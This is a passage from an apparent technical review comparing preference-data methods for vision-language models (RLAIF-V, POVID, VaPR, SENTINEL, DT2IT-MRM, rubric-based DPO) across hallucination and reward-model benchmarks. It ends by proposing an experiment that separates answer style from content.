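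| Model, all from LLaVA 1.5 7B | Object HalBench, response level, from the RLAIF-V paper (lower is better) | Object HalBench, response level, from the SENTINEL paper (lower is better) | AMBER yes/no accuracy, from the RLAIF-V paper | HallusionBench accuracy, from the SENTINEL paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 54.5% | 52.7% | 73.5 | 46.9 |
| HA-DPO | 39.9% | 37.0% | 75.2 | 47.7 |
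| POVID | 48.1% | 33.4% | 82.9 | 46.6 |
| RLAIF-V | 10.5% | 7.8% | 76.8 | 35.4 |

The ranking depends mostly on the type of test. In free descriptions, RLAIF-V hallucinates far less than the other two. On questions with fixed answers, it often does worse. Even the RLAIF-V paper reports POVID 6 points ahead of it on AMBER, and on HallusionBench RLAIF-V falls 11 points below the untrained model. It also scores lowest of the four on VQAv2, a general test of visual question answering, with 75.2 against 78.5 for the untrained model.

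RLAIF-V and VaPR can each report a real win on tests that resemble their own training data. RLAIF-V builds its pairs by counting false claims in whole responses, and Object HalBench counts false objects in descriptions. VaPR trains on corrected counts, colours, positions and yes/no answers. Most of its ten benchmarks ask about such things, and none measures false objects in free descriptions.

The RLAIF-V and VaPR papers both report results on MMStar, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, and both rank the older methods in the same order, though the gaps between scores are small. RLAIF-V scores 35.4 in its own paper and 33.7 in VaPR's, POVID scores 34.3 and 33.3, and HA-DPO scores 32.9 in both. VaPR scores 34.7 in its own paper.

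Measurements also vary between papers. POVID's hallucination rate on Object HalBench is 48.1% in one paper and 33.4% in another, a difference large enough to reverse its ranking against HA-DPO but too small to eliminate RLAIF-V's lead.

Like RLAIF-V, SENTINEL samples from the model being trained. It samples single sentences and checks them with two object detectors. In each pair, the chosen sentence mentions only objects that are in the photo, the rejected sentence mentions an absent object, and both follow the same preceding text. Peng and colleagues report about 92% less hallucination on Object HalBench, better results on HallusionBench and no loss on VQAv2. RLAIF-V's losses therefore probably come from something other than same-model sampling, such as its labels or its longer training. A model penalised for every false claim may become too ready to deny that something is in the photo.

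The methods can also complement each other. Yu and colleagues found that hallucination fell further when they added either HA-DPO's pairs or RLHF-V's human-corrected pairs to the RLAIF-V data. That would be surprising if either added set mainly taught a model to recognise a style.

### Reward models trained on equally many pairs

Zhang and colleagues compared DT2IT-MRM's data with equally many pairs from existing sets, which removes data volume as an explanation. Besides RLAIF-V and VLFeedback, the comparison covers MM-RLHF and MMPR:

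| Training pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF (50,000) | 51.2% | 75.7% | 94.7% | 71.2% |
| DT2IT-MRM (50,000) | 75.9% | 78.0% | 77.1% | 77.5% |
| RLAIF-V (83,000) | 77.9% | 71.9% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| DT2IT-MRM (83,000) | 76.3% | 79.1% | 76.5% | 78.5% |
| VLFeedback (317,000) | 63.4% | 74.9% | 81.8% | 72.7% |
| DT2IT-MRM (317,000) | 77.9% | 79.1% | 80.6% | 78.9% |
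| MMPR (337,000) | 70.9% | 64.4% | 73.5% | 65.9% |
| DT2IT-MRM (337,000) | 77.7% | 78.8% | 81.2% | 78.7% |

A reward model trained on MM-RLHF's pairs is right 94.7% of the time on that project's benchmark but barely better than chance on VL-RewardBench. The project's own reward model scores 82% and 50.2% on the same two benchmarks, so the gap isn't limited to one training run.

A shortcut specific to the data set would produce this pattern. If the benchmark's answers come from the same pool of models as those in MM-RLHF, recognising the models whose answers often win would help on that benchmark but be useless or misleading elsewhere.

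Other explanations also fit. The benchmark probably shares MM-RLHF's question types and annotation rules, which would help a reward model that had learned the content properly. The gap between 94.7% and 77.1% is also only 30 of the benchmark's 170 pairs. Judging from the published scores, about 60% of VL-RewardBench's pairs test hallucination, while MM-RLHF's annotators also rewarded useful detail. A reward model that had correctly learned from them to value detail could fail many of the hallucination pairs.

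Results on Multimodal RewardBench, which has 4,711 pairs, provide some evidence against a pure style shortcut. A reward model trained on MM-RLHF data scores within 2.3 points of one trained on DT2IT-MRM's data. It would probably do much worse if it had learned only to recognise MM-RLHF's generators. Testing it on MM-RLHF pairs where the usually preferred generator lost would distinguish a style shortcut from other explanations better than another benchmark would.

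Whether the same model wrote both answers in a pair doesn't predict how the datasets rank in the table. MMPR groups answers from one model by whether the final result is correct, yet it has the lowest overall accuracy, well below VLFeedback and MM-RLHF, which mix answers from different models. Zhang and colleagues object that checking only the final answer ignores errors in the reasoning.

### A test on a newer model

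*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026; a different team from RLAIF-V's) compares two ways of building preference pairs from 32 answers per prompt, sampled from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open model from late 2025. Outcome-based filtering sorts the answers by their final result. The paper's own method, rDPO, uses a rubric, a checklist written for each question. A judge gives each item no credit, half credit or full credit. A chosen answer must satisfy nearly all the essential items, and a rejected one must clearly fail some.

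| Training | AI2D (diagrams) | ChartQA (charts) | M3CoT (multi-step reasoning) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 82.3 | 77.0 | 81.1 |
| Outcome-based pairs | 78.5 | 75.5 | 73.5 | 75.8 |
| Rubric-based pairs | 86.0 | 83.0 | 79.1 | 82.7 |

Both runs use the same starting model, sampling and training recipe. The model being trained wrote every answer, so authorship can't explain the gap of almost 7 points. Same-model sampling doesn't protect against poor labels on a newer model either, where training on outcome-based pairs gave worse results than no preference training. But the two filters may keep different numbers of pairs, and either could favour longer or shorter answers, so the gap can't be attributed to label quality alone.

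In the same paper's ablations on an in-house benchmark, pairing answers with the largest gap in score gave 61.0, compared with 60.8 for random pairs above a minimum gap. Pairing by largest gap can widen any style difference linked to the score, but it did no visible harm in this pipeline. Removing the limit of two appearances per answer had a larger effect, lowering the benchmark result to 59.3. This fits the concern that models learn the quirks of a frequently repeated answer along with its content.

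Style can also affect the benchmark score itself. Qwen3-VL tends to write long answers with a lot of markdown, and instructing it to be concise, without any training, lowered its score on the in-house benchmark from 59.5 to 52.4. Some of that drop may come from shorter reasoning, which is a change in content rather than style. Still, if two construction methods lead a model to write answers of different lengths, their scores can differ by several points even if the model uses images equally well after both.

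Yu, Hong and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL on MMPR, whose answers come from other models. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers before DPO gave the lowest loss and the highest reward accuracy. They suspect that the model in one of the other runs had to resolve formatting differences before it could learn from the preferences. As with POVID, high reward accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model learned style or content.

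### What a clean experiment would hold fixed

None of these comparisons varies style alone. The table lists which of five other factors each one holds fixed:

| Comparison | Prompts | Errors | Labels | Number of pairs | On-policy status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released models | No | No | No | No | No |
| VaPR and SIMA, retrained | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| VaPR and POVID, retrained | No | No | Same rule | No | Roughly |
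| Reward models on equally many pairs | No | No | No | Yes | Not applicable |
| Outcome and rubric filters | Mostly | No | No | Unclear | Yes |

RLAIF-V's experiment with human-written chosen answers kept the prompts the same, but it changed the style and the on-policy status together.

A cleaner test could start from two sets of claims for each image, a correct one and one with a single error that the model in training actually makes. People check both once. A writer model then expresses each set of claims in two styles, such as plain prose and padded prose that adds no claims. For the photo of four planes, this gives four texts: "four" and "six", each in a plain and a padded version. From these texts, a developer can build three training sets:

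| Training set | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | Correct, plain in half the pairs and padded in the rest | Wrong, in the same style as the chosen answer |
| Plain wins | Correct and plain | Wrong and padded |
| Padded wins | Correct and padded | Wrong and plain |

All three sets have the same prompts, errors, labels and number of pairs. The chosen answers also make the same claims in each set, so their accuracy is constant. Averaged over the two confounded sets, plain and padded texts appear on each side as often as they do in the matched set. If the matched set does better than the average of the two confounded sets, the reason must be how the styles are paired, not that one style makes better training text. Sets in which the plain answer is chosen in 70% or 90% of pairs would show how strong a confound has to be before it does harm.

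The effect of using on-policy text should be tested separately because, as Yang and colleagues point out, expert corrections can make an answer more accurate while making it less like the model's own writing. The developer can build all three sets twice, once with text from the model in training and once with text from an outside model. Training on the matched set should give the best results in both versions if style confounds are the problem. If the problem is distance from the model's own writing, the outside text should give worse results even when the styles match. The plain and padded versions should also be about equally probable under the reference model, because otherwise changing the style will also change that distance.

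The test needs several training runs per set because benchmark noise is large. If Object HalBench uses one description for each of its 300 photos, a hallucination rate of 25% has a margin of error of about 5 points. The evaluation should include yes/no questions and a measure of coverage as well as free descriptions, since RLAIF-V's results differ so much between them. Reporting answer length would show whether it changes along with the scores.

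Three sets, two sources of text and five runs of each combination make 30 training runs per starting model. With 10,000 prompts, the outside model would write 40,000 short answers, which would cost roughly $400 at the price Wadhawan and colleagues paid for VaPR's edits.
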